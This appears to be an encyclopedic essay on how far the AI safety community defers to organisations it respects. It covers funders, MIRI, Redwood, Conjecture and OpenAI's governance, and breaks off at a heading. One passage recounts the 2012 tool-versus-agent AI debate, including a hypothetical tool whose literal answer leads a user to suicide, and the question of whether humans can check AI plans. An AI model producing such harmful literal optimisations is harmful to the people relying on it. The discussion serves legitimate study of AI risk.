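# Deference and scrutiny in the AI safety community: how far to trust the organisations it respects

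## The community, its organisations, and what deference means

The AI safety community is a loose group of researchers, funders, forum writers and campaigners who work to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. It has grown since the early 2000s from the ideas of a few writers, chiefly the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It overlaps with two movements, effective altruism (EA) and rationalism. EA tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Rationalism is an online movement that formed around Yudkowsky's writing and emphasises reasoning from evidence and probability.

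People in this community often have to act on what an organisation says about itself. A graduate weighs a job offer from an AI company that describes itself as careful. A donor reads a research group's account of its own results, and a legislative aide has to decide whether a company's safety policy makes a new law unnecessary. Few of them have the training to check what they are told, and fewer have access to the models and internal documents that would show whether it is true, so they have to decide how far to rely on the organisation's reputation.

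### Four kinds of organisation

Frontier labs build the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Evaluators test those models or review what the companies say about their safety. METR, for instance, measures what AI systems can do on their own and reviews companies' risk reports, while Epoch AI collects data on AI progress and builds benchmarks. An evaluator's independence depends on who pays it, what access it gets and whether it may publish its findings. Research nonprofits, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (originally the Singularity Institute) and Redwood Research, study how to make AI systems safe. Funders pay for much of this work. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

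Staff, money and friendship connect all four. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and later helped to found Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. According to an AFP explainer in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, he was once the roommate of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier lab Anthropic, and is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, who co-founded Anthropic with her brother. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud in 2024, financed EA projects and was an early investor in Anthropic. Dario Amodei says he does not belong to the EA movement.

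Each such tie is a conflict of interest because it could bias a judgement, whether or not it does. A small field would probably produce some of these ties even if everyone behaved impeccably, since the few people who took the subject seriously early on were bound to meet and hire one another. But the ties can be hard to follow, even for people close to them. In *Ozzie Gooen's Shortform*, a running thread on the effective altruism movement's main forum, Gooen was a little sad to find that Coefficient Giving's team for setting priorities among global catastrophic risks no longer existed. Gooen had heard that the funder removed or restructured the team in mid-2025 and did not think there had been a public announcement. Gooen thought a clearer public account of how the funder relates to the movement would be useful.

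### A study of the community from outside

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, a postdoctoral scholar at UCLA, and several co-authors tried to explain how this community keeps itself going. They examined four places where its members meet and work: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, safety research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes the study as an ethnography in which the researchers observed forums, forecasting platforms and competitions.

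Ahmed and her co-authors argue that the overlapping groups now form a single "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and that its four sites reinforce each other. In their imaginary example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, chooses a career in AI risk, takes a job building language models at a tech company and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. One community has supplied the student's reading and shaped the choice of career. A prize competition can work in a similar way, because its funder chooses the question and the judges. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Ahmed and colleagues also noted a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone comes to think alike.

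Ahmed gave some of the background in a podcast conversation with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. The work began in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's money was flowing into a community that Ahmed already saw as tightly knit and well placed for influence. Some computer science professors used grants from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund to buy themselves out of a term's teaching and, by Ahmed's account, did not look into the ideas behind the money. Other people told Ahmed that they disagreed with parts of EA but liked the community. Ahmed also said that she and colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's EA connection. If this is at all common, it matters a good deal here, because outsiders cannot take a connection into account if they don't know about it.

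The study aims to give a "rich analytical description" of one community. That can show that channels for spreading opinion exist, but not how often members take an organisation's word unchecked, or whether they go wrong when they do. By design, the study does not examine parallel communities in depth, so it gives no measure of whether AI safety is more closed than, say, the rival field of AI ethics. Ahmed is also a critic of the field. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she calls its ideas "pretty niche" and objects that they draw far more funding than work on the everyday harms of AI. The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* about AI and power, whose contributors reviewed one another's work. Jacob Metcalf, one of the issue's editors, defended the arrangement to Hendrix. He said earlier reviewers had objected that such papers were too negative about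 the community or generalised too much, which he took as pressure against criticism. The reviewers' objections and Metcalf's complaint may both be justified, but review by sympathetic colleagues is still a weaker test than review by hostile ones.

Journalists who follow the field closely have also called it insular. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world outside universities, researchers left behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths. One reader replied in the comments that most scholars in MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, publish at mainstream conferences, and that the teams behind the year's two most widely read AI forecasts had worked closely together even though the forecasts sharply disagreed.

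Some insiders share the worry. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, an interviewer spoke to 17 people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to answer from their own picture of the world and avoid deferring to others, and one of the questions was what mistakes the community had made. The answers varied widely, but *Big Picture AI Safety* lists among the common ones being too insular, thinking too little for oneself, and supporting the leading AI companies in a way that fed a race between them. The interviews did not measure how far members trust Anthropic, OpenAI or any other lab, and 17 people would be too few to do so.

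### Trust, reliance, deference and scrutiny

Suppose a mechanic tells you that your brakes are good for another year, and you plan a drive through the mountains. You are relying on the mechanic, because you will suffer if the work is not sound. You can rely on someone without warm feelings or even much confidence, since this may be the only garage in town. If you trust the mechanic, you also expect them to look out for you, so you will feel betrayed and not merely unlucky if the brakes fail because of a lie. Deference is believing that the brakes are sound because the mechanic said so, without looking at the reasons. Scrutiny would mean taking the car to a second garage that has nothing to gain from the answer and having the brake pads measured.

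These attitudes don't always occur together in practice. An engineer can take a job at a frontier lab, and so rely on it heavily, while doubting everything it publishes about risk. Scrutiny also doesn't have to express distrust. Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on trust and audit, argues that a good audit reveals who is trustworthy, and so gives people reasons to grant or refuse trust.

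"Do you trust Anthropic?" is also too coarse a question. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, quoted in REF's *O'Neill 1*, a British summary of research impact, says that placing trust well requires a sense of other people's "competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matters". For organisations under commercial or political strain, it helps to think of reliability as conduct under pressure. A lab may be competent, in that its staff can measure whether a model is dangerous, and honest, in that it reports the result even when it is awkward. But good papers and candid blog posts reveal little about whether the lab will delay a profitable product while a rival ships one. Much of the community's evidence about an admired organisation concerns its competence and honesty. Its reliability shows only when keeping a promise conflicts with its interests, and by then the graduate has taken the job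 and the donor has sent the money.

### Judging an expert without being one

All of this assumes that an outsider can tell a good organisation from a bad one, and two philosophers have disagreed about how far that is possible. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) notes that everyone believes many things for which they personally have no evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Suppose an expert has good evidence for a claim, and a layperson has none but has good reason to think the expert has done the necessary inquiry. Hardwig argues that the layperson's belief in the claim is then rational, even though the layperson's reasons add nothing to the case for the claim itself.

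Hardwig concludes that where real expertise exists, it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. The layperson has not done the inquiry, may be unable to do it, cannot assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Asking a second expert about the first is sensible, but the layperson then depends on the second expert too. Experts also depend on one another. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it had been reached.

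Two qualifications matter for AI safety. Hardwig defines an expert as someone who has inquired into a subject at length, whether or not they are right, and the expert's opinion deserves extra weight only where such inquiry improves the chances of being right. This seems a fair assumption for measurements of what a current model can do, but critics of the field would deny it for forecasts of whether a future AI system will escape human control. Hardwig also lets a layperson refuse to defer for reasons unrelated to the subject, if they suspect that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, will not admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more for a layperson than for a peer, because a peer can test the argument directly.

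Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what a novice can do when two experts contradict each other. Hardwig thought that the novice must suspend judgement or choose on some non-rational basis, unless there is a way to rank the experts. Goldman thinks a novice can sometimes do better. He distinguishes the objective expert, who holds a large stock of true beliefs in a field and can apply it to new questions, from the reputational expert, whom people widely believe to be one. A novice sees only the reputation. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique, sets out the novice's two options, which are to judge the issue directly or to judge the people who testify about it. Goldman takes the second and lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use.

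1. The arguments that each expert gives, including how well each one answers the other's objections.
2. Agreement from further experts on one side or the other.
3. Appraisals of the experts by people qualified to rate them, which include degrees and other credentials.
4. Interests and biases, as in a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, where 38% of the studies that nonprofits had sponsored reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies had sponsored.
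5. Past track records, which a novice can sometimes read because a claim that only experts can assess today, such as the date of a distant eclipse, may be one that anybody can check when the day comes.

Agreement is the easiest of these to miscount. Goldman uses probability to show that a second person's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the first when she is right than when she is wrong. To put illustrative numbers on his argument, suppose an expert accepts 80% of the true claims in a field and 20% of the false ones. Learning that she accepts a claim multiplies the odds in its favour by four, which raises an even chance to 80%. If a second, equally good expert reached the same view independently, the odds multiply by four again and the chance rises to about 94%. But if the second person believes whatever the first believes, he would have agreed whether the claim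 was true or false, so the chance stays at 80%, however many more followers agree. Someone who echoes the first expert only 40% of the time also adds nothing if he is as likely to echo her errors as her truths.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but denies that it always is, and argues that Goldman's formal proof needs an assumption he is not entitled to make. The philosopher John Pollock raised a different objection with Goldman privately, saying that a novice who knows of no link between two experts may presume that there is none. Goldman replied that people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, even when neither has influenced the other.

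## Reviews of allied research groups: the Singularity Institute, Redwood and Conjecture

Few people outside the AI safety community have studied the subject closely, so a novice who wants a qualified appraisal of one of its groups usually has to rely on insiders. It therefore matters a lot how frankly insiders review one another. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute under his own name. Over the next seven years the funder he helped to build gave the institute about $6.9 million. In 2023 an anonymous account called Omega criticised two younger groups, the nonprofit Redwood Research and the for-profit startup Conjecture, and the people behind the account soon had to defend their own conduct.

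### Karnofsky's case against the institute

GiveWell's readers kept asking it to evaluate the institute. Karnofsky, writing for GiveWell (2010), had already called the risks from AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed them off, but he did not think the institute was a good place for a donor's money.

The institute argued, roughly, that within 20 to 100 years somebody might build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every way that matters. It would try to maximise a utility function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is, and nobody would be able to stop it. The institute held that most possible rules leave out nearly everything humans care about, so someone had to work out in advance how to write a "Friendly" one.

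In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky thought that this plan would probably end in disaster even if SI carried it out well. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% even if a hundred of the ablest people alive had checked an apparently airtight proof that the AGI was Friendly. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers have proved a system secure and later found a mistake in the proof or a gap in their definition of security. Nobody could test the Friendliness theory by experiment before the world's safety depended on it.

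Karnofsky also thought that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, compares many routes, scores them and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would best maximise some quantity, given the data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Since programmers can write the calculating step without the acting step, he expected AGI to work as a tool by default, and he thought such a tool could help people solve the Friendliness problem. He found almost nothing from the institute on why AGI would have to be an agent.

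His last technical objection was that the institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to AGI. If specialised AI programs changed the world first, he argued, a theory written in 2012 would probably be useless, like a design for Facebook made before computers existed. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to seem meaningless or irrelevant. He concluded that the institute's work would probably have no effect, and that if it did have one, it would increase the risk of extinction.

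Karnofsky was just as doubtful about the organisation. Its supporters talked as though they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to match. It had published little, had few impressive endorsements, and let its staff spend much of their time on forum posts and rationality training. In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget. He rejected the argument that the stakes justified a donation even if the institute had only a tiny chance of success. He said donors who cared about human extinction could put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds charitable gifts until the donor picks a recipient, and wait for something better. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply.

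### What the institute conceded

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director since November 2011, read Karnofsky's draft and said its complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but never clearly answered in the institute's writing. In a comment under the published post, he described what he had found and changed. Before September 2011 the institute had no strategic plan and no working donor database, ignored its accountant's advice, and monitored its money so loosely that a thief took $118,000 before anyone noticed. It now had monthly progress reports, and three or four people regularly checked the accounts. When another commenter credited the improvements to better funding, Muehlhauser disagreed. He said most of them came straight out of a beginner's guide to running nonprofits, and that the institute had lacked "general rationality". He added that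 as an intern in April 2011 he had felt uncomfortable asking people to donate.

This list confirms most of what Karnofsky said about management. It does not show that his review caused the reforms, because Muehlhauser dated many of them to the eight months before the review appeared.

In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser also accepted that the institute's arguments were often vague and that its people, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. He defended the time spent building a movement on the grounds that a research team would need several million dollars a year and a supply of gifted mathematicians, and the institute had neither. One reader reported that an accounting student would never give to a charity without an outside audit. Muehlhauser replied that he was hiring a bookkeeper first and could only pay for an audit out of donations.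 According to the same discussion, the institute's board had expected donors to punish it for reporting the theft but had reported it anyway. A commenter said that at least one other charity had suffered a larger theft and told nobody. Yudkowsky said he had never claimed to be good at managing people.

Yudkowsky conceded much less on tool AI. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) he argued that a machine that only makes suggestions still has to choose them by some rule, and that the rule can go wrong. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool answers, accurately, that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. He added that people can't always check a suggestion. If a program proposes a DNA sequence to cure cancer, for example, no human can verify how the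 resulting protein will fold. He also denied that software usually waits for permission, giving high-frequency trading programs and cars that adjust their own fuel mix as counterexamples. He concluded that making tools safe would require the same specialists the institute wanted to train.

Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might turn out to be the right design, and said he had made little progress in stating precisely what a human's approval adds. Karnofsky replied in the comments with a procedure based on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. A program would calculate AIXI's best plan, print it in readable form and answer questions about it, and people would adjust the program until the plans looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI can only pursue goals about its own sensory input, and that nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world or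 how to tell what its internal models referred to.

Karnofsky's prediction has fared only moderately well. Chatbots that answer when asked fit his picture of a tool, but AI companies now also sell agents that act for their users. Muehlhauser had warned that turning tools into agents would be profitable. Karnofsky's own view had changed before these agents went on sale. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled thinking that the tool-agent distinction might explain why AI experts seemed unworried, an idea he gave up after getting to know more of them. A longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), lists the importance of metrics and feedback loops among the subjects on which his views had shifted. The lack of feedback loops had been one of his main complaints against the institute.

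### Why money followed a critical review

None of this persuaded Karnofsky to recommend the institute in 2012. He replied to Muehlhauser that the broader a group's mission, the more impressive the group has to be. In 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and turned to mathematical research. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a discussion that October in which Karnofsky still pressed for details such as who was doing what. Yudkowsky's next task was to write up the open problems in Friendly AI, perhaps on Facebook first.

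In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to judge MIRI's research itself. MIRI picked five papers or results from the previous 18 months, most of them about assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to settle. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) split the four written papers, with two advisers reading each. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as reviewers, and withheld all their names. The fifth item, an unpublished result called logical induction, went only to Christiano and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey.

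Most reviewers thought the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, but the outside reviewer of one paper thought that relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy judged the output as a whole to be about what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. That may be true of difficult early work, but it also means that a bad review could hardly count against MIRI.

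Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI between nothing and $1.5 million a year and settled on $500,000 for one year. It was unsure of its verdict because so few people were qualified to judge. It thought that MIRI attracted thoughtful researchers to a neglected problem and might improve, and it wanted to reward MIRI's early writing on value alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that humans would endorse. Part of the money paid MIRI back for staff time spent on the review. However, Open Philanthropy complained that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had put some mainstream researchers off the subject.

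When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it described the reviews as generally negative and most of the criticism as reasonable. But it defended the two papers the reviewers had liked least, because those papers had led to logical induction.

Open Philanthropy announced $3.75 million over three years in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), two and a half times the previous annual rate. The main reason was that one unnamed machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had reviewed the institute's logical induction result very positively. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, on balance, after consulting its own advisers. In 2019 it gave a further $2,652,500 over two years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019).

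Open Philanthropy's record here is better than you would guess from the sums alone. It published its doubts alongside its grant, chose an amount meant to express lukewarm support, and named the evidence that later changed its mind. But it granted a great deal of money because of the enthusiasm of a single expert, whom readers could not identify. Its new argument was that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. That is more than the tiny chance Karnofsky had refused to bet on in 2012, but it is not obvious how anyone could measure the difference.

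The reviewers also came from a small circle. Amodei commented on Karnofsky's draft in 2012, joined the discussion in 2013 and advised on the review in 2016, and Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, Amodei's company. Christiano, who had thought about these problems the longest, was also the adviser most hopeful about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suspected that he understood the work better than the other advisers did. It had also asked for papers by newer staff, partly to avoid any Christiano had helped write.

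### Omega on Redwood Research

Redwood began work in 2021, and by early 2023 it had received about $21 million, $20 million of it from Open Philanthropy. Omega thought it had little to show for the money. Two technical researchers, one senior and one junior, wrote the first post in the series, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), and counted two Redwood papers accepted at conferences. Much of Redwood's other work was unpublished, and the part their contacts had seen was generally weaker.

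They put this down largely to a lack of senior machine learning researchers. Their best evidence was a project in adversarial training, which means training a model on examples chosen to make it fail. Redwood wanted a language model that would never continue a story with somebody getting hurt, and its staff wrote in September 2022 that they had fallen well short. Omega replied that hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade failing at similar problems, so a proper reading of the literature would have saved time and money. The critics wrote after the result was known, so it is hard to say whether the failure was foreseeable.

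Omega also listed Redwood's ties to its main funder, Open Philanthropy. One of Open Philanthropy's co-chief executives sat on Redwood's board. Another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and two of Redwood's leaders were or had been in relationships with a second grantmaker. Open Philanthropy staff worked in an office that Redwood ran. On this account, Redwood had little reason to publish for outside evaluators, because its main funder could learn about its work in person. Omega said only that such conflicts "might be partly responsible" for the size of the grants, and offered no direct evidence that they were.

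Redwood saw *Critiques of Redwood Research* (2023) before publication and sent corrections, for which Omega thanked it. Some mistakes got through, but readers seem to have found the post useful, and their disagreements with it were ordinary. Omega had called Redwood by far the best-funded nonprofit lab on Open Philanthropy's list, and one commenter pointed out that OpenAI had received $30 million while it was still a nonprofit. The same commenter thought it normal, even responsible, for a funder to take a seat on the board of a group it supports. Another reader suggested three things Redwood could do with few resources and asked for such proposals in future reports.

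### Omega on Conjecture

The second post, on Conjecture, caused far more trouble. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the company in London in late 2021, raised roughly $10 million, mostly from venture capitalists, and grew it from 4 staff to at least 22. In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), Omega judged that Conjecture's public research, taken together, would not meet the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than that for a main conference. Omega also criticised Conjecture's posts for not separating evidence from speculation, and its team for having little experience. In Omega's view, the company had grown before it had results and had no clear plan for what to do when profit and safety conflicted.

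Conjecture had already conceded some of this. It had publicly admitted that its research team was inexperienced, and had written in a retrospective that it put too much into one of its best-known posts, which describes language models as simulators of many possible characters. It told Omega it was now more excited about a new plan to build AI that reasons in recognisably human steps. Omega found the plan hard to assess because Conjecture was keeping the details secret for safety reasons. Opinion on the earlier work was divided. A reader who defended it said it had influenced independent researchers, and Omega counted this in Conjecture's favour.

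Omega's most serious allegations concerned Leahy's character. It claimed that he and Conjecture had presented the company to investors as keen on products and to the safety community as mainly concerned with safety. It also alleged that Conjecture had exaggerated its standing when dealing with governments. Omega gave almost no details because its sources had asked for confidentiality, and it acknowledged that this made the charges hard for Conjecture to answer. When questioned, Omega said it had heard the claim about investors from several people, some of whom had spoken to the investors and others to Conjecture's leaders. A commenter who apparently had contacts at Conjecture was not convinced, and the exchange did not settle whether the allegations were true.

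Other complaints about Leahy rested on public facts that were open to interpretation. He had helped found EleutherAI, which set out to release large language models openly, and later ran a company with one of the strictest secrecy policies in the field. Omega thought this showed poor judgement. It could also show that he had changed his mind about a danger. Omega agreed that this can be commendable but complained that Leahy had explained the change poorly.

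Omega printed Conjecture's response with the post but was sad that the company did not engage more. Readers objected most to the advice. One, who claimed no stake in defending Conjecture, said that telling people not to join the company, or telling it to stop hiring junior staff, would require extremely strong evidence. Omega revised its recommendation to say that most other safety organisations would generally be better places to work, though it still opposes new funding until Conjecture deals with the main concerns. Omega also published an introduction explaining why it was writing the series, which it had neglected to do earlier.

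### What a name, access and money bought

| | Karnofsky, 2012 | Open Philanthropy, 2016 | Omega, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | His own | Named staff and advisers, anonymous academics | None |
| Access | Public material, plus long talks with supporters | MIRI's staff and an unpublished result | Public material and confidential sources |
| Money at stake | GiveWell's recommendation | Up to $1.5 million a year | None |
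| Time | Several years of occasional study | About 100 hours by Dewey alone, plus the reviews and a day-long meeting | At least 50 hours on Redwood, "many weekends" on Conjecture |
| Draft shared with the group | Yes | Yes | Yes, both times |

All three reviewers showed their drafts to the group they were criticising, so a failure to share drafts cannot explain why Omega was received more harshly. Money probably explains some of the difference. The institute was short of funds, and Karnofsky had told a large audience of donors to withhold donations, so it had good reason to answer carefully. Its senior staff spent far more time responding than charities usually spend on a funder's questions. Redwood and Conjecture could have ignored Omega without losing a grant, although a bad reputation might have made it harder for them to recruit.

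*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* (2023), a reply on the effective altruism forum, accepts that anonymity has its uses for whistleblowers. But it argues that people have a right to face an accuser who attacks their character or wants their funding stopped, and it calls on Omega to disclose its authors' funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest. This is a strong point against the Conjecture post. Goldman's novice is supposed to look at an expert's interests and track record, and Omega's readers could see neither. Omega described its authors only as a technical researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical member of the community. The introduction to the Redwood post had warned readers not to assume that its authors were unbiased or had nothing to gain.

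The reviewers' anonymity matters little for charges that anyone can check, such as how many papers Redwood has produced or who sits on its board. It matters more for the claim about Conjecture's investors, because readers had to rely on an unknown author's opinion of unknown sources. Omega seems to have understood this, since it told readers to make up their own minds and not defer, "especially to an anonymous group of individuals!"

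A rule against anonymous criticism would still deter some informed critics. Omega thought that signing real names would be professionally unwise, and described Redwood as a partial gatekeeper to effective altruism's central institutions. Karnofsky could sign because GiveWell did not depend on the institute for anything. Researchers who hope to be hired or funded by the groups they know best are less free to sign, and they are often the ones with something to report. One commenter in *Omega's Shortform* (2023) strongly disagreed with both critiques but wanted more people to examine the field's organisations after the collapse of Bankman-Fried's company FTX. The same commenter thought the most important part of the Conjecture post was the pages on Leahy's character, which were also the hardest for readers to check.

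## OpenAI: early support and later disillusion

Open Philanthropy made a bigger bet on OpenAI than on any of these groups. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million, 50% more than Redwood had received from it by early 2023. OpenAI was then a nonprofit research lab just over a year old. Investors now value it at $852 billion, and many people who once wished it well feel it tricked them.

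### Why people backed it

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015. They pledged $1 billion between them, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*. Google was well ahead in AI at the time. Altman later testified that the founders did not want any one person to be in charge of AGI, Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*.

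OpenAI's nonprofit form was a large part of its appeal to people worried about AI, because a nonprofit has no shareholders to demand a return. Its 2020 certificate of incorporation "irrevocably" dedicates its property to the charitable purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's 2018 charter also included a "stop and assist" clause, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with another careful project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Nobody was close to AGI in 2018, so the promise required no immediate sacrifice, but no other leading lab had made a similar one.

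OpenAI also employed researchers whom the community already trusted, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had both advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's papers. Their presence was good evidence that OpenAI could do competent safety research, but weaker evidence of what the company would do once safety required sacrifices.

### The $30 million grant

Open Philanthropy (2017) gave the money as general support, at $10 million a year for three years. That was 20 times the annual rate of its grant to MIRI the year before. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, and said the case for the grant depended on that. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, basic research and early analysis of policy problems.

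Open Philanthropy explained the size of the grant by reasoning that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Events ten years ahead were very hard to predict, so being close to an important lab seemed better than funding one line of research. Open Philanthropy was also comfortable with the amount because OpenAI had plenty of other money. It was right that OpenAI would matter, but the grant also depended on whether a partner could steer the lab.

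Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to it as well as OpenAI researchers, that both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It had also relied heavily on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind were the leading labs of the right kind. It did not name the advisers behind that judgement, but at least two of the people it normally consulted worked for OpenAI. OpenAI staff reviewed the explanation of the grant before it was published. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing all this, which let readers give its judgement less weight, though few of them could have made a better one themselves.

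Open Philanthropy was among those who had doubts at the time. When OpenAI launched, it stressed spreading AI widely, but Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI, though it said it would not be surprised if some arose later.

Hoffman (2017) was more hostile in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, arguing that if $30 million was not a meaningful sum to OpenAI, the lab must have wanted something else from the deal. Hoffman thought it wanted validation as a safety project, and that Open Philanthropy was putting its reputation behind the lab in return for a board seat. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined. A forum commenter who had looked into the history gave a friendlier account, saying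 that young organisations often offer board seats to big backers and that Altman simply invited Open Philanthropy to join in. Both accounts could be true, because a funder known for careful research would lend OpenAI credibility whether or not anybody had planned it.

### The capped-profit company and the departures to Anthropic

In 2019 OpenAI decided that it needed more money than a nonprofit could raise, so it created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. It capped investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit's mission.

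OpenAI announced the new company openly, so anyone could judge whether a cap that high would restrain anybody, but outsiders could not see how long the founders had been considering such a company. According to KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), the founders had already decided that they needed a for-profit arm before Musk ended his involvement, and he left the board in 2018. They were therefore discussing the idea within about a year of Open Philanthropy's grant, if not earlier. Much of the evidence about those discussions came out in 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit that Musk, by then the owner of a rival AI company, had filed in 2024 accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission.

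OpenAI denied having promised to remain a nonprofit, and said that Musk had also wanted a for-profit, with himself in control. It also had a real funding problem, since donors were never likely to pay for computing on Google's scale. But people had supported OpenAI partly because it had no investors, and it took on investors in 2019.

Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Their reasons were not very clear. OpenAI parted from them on friendly terms and said their new project would probably focus more on research and less on products. An outsider could take this as an ordinary difference over strategy or as a warning from the people who knew OpenAI best. The lack of public complaints did not show which reading was right, because OpenAI was already asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it.

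### The board removes Altman, then takes him back

The nonprofit's board could still dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) recounts that the board said he "was not consistently candid" with it. Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. The staff rebelled, Sutskever wrote that he "deeply regretted" his part, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever and several other directors left the board.

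Supporters of the nonprofit structure had counted on the board's power to dismiss the chief executive. The episode showed that the board formally had this power but could not enforce a dismissal when the staff wanted their chief executive back. At the time, outsiders had little more than the board's brief statement to explain its decision, so they could not tell whether it had uncovered something serious or handled an ordinary quarrel badly.

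More came out under oath in 2026. Sutskever testified that he had spent months gathering evidence before the dismissal. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite. She also said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". This is the most serious part of the testimony for safety, because such a board is useless if an executive can bypass it by misreporting legal advice.

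Not all of Murati's evidence favoured the old board. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she had wanted Altman to stay, pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and feared that the company would fall apart. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it. Neither witness is neutral, since Murati runs a rival AI startup and Zilis now works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

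When asked in court whether he was trustworthy, Altman said "I believe so". He accepted that he had not always told the truth in his life and that he had heard of business associates calling him a liar. He responded to most of the specific accusations by saying he was not aware of them or by asking to see the testimony.

The jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge then dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Bloomberg Law notes that the case went to appeal with its core claims untested. Murati's account of the safety board therefore remains an allegation, though a senior executive made it under oath.

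### Twenty per cent of the computing power

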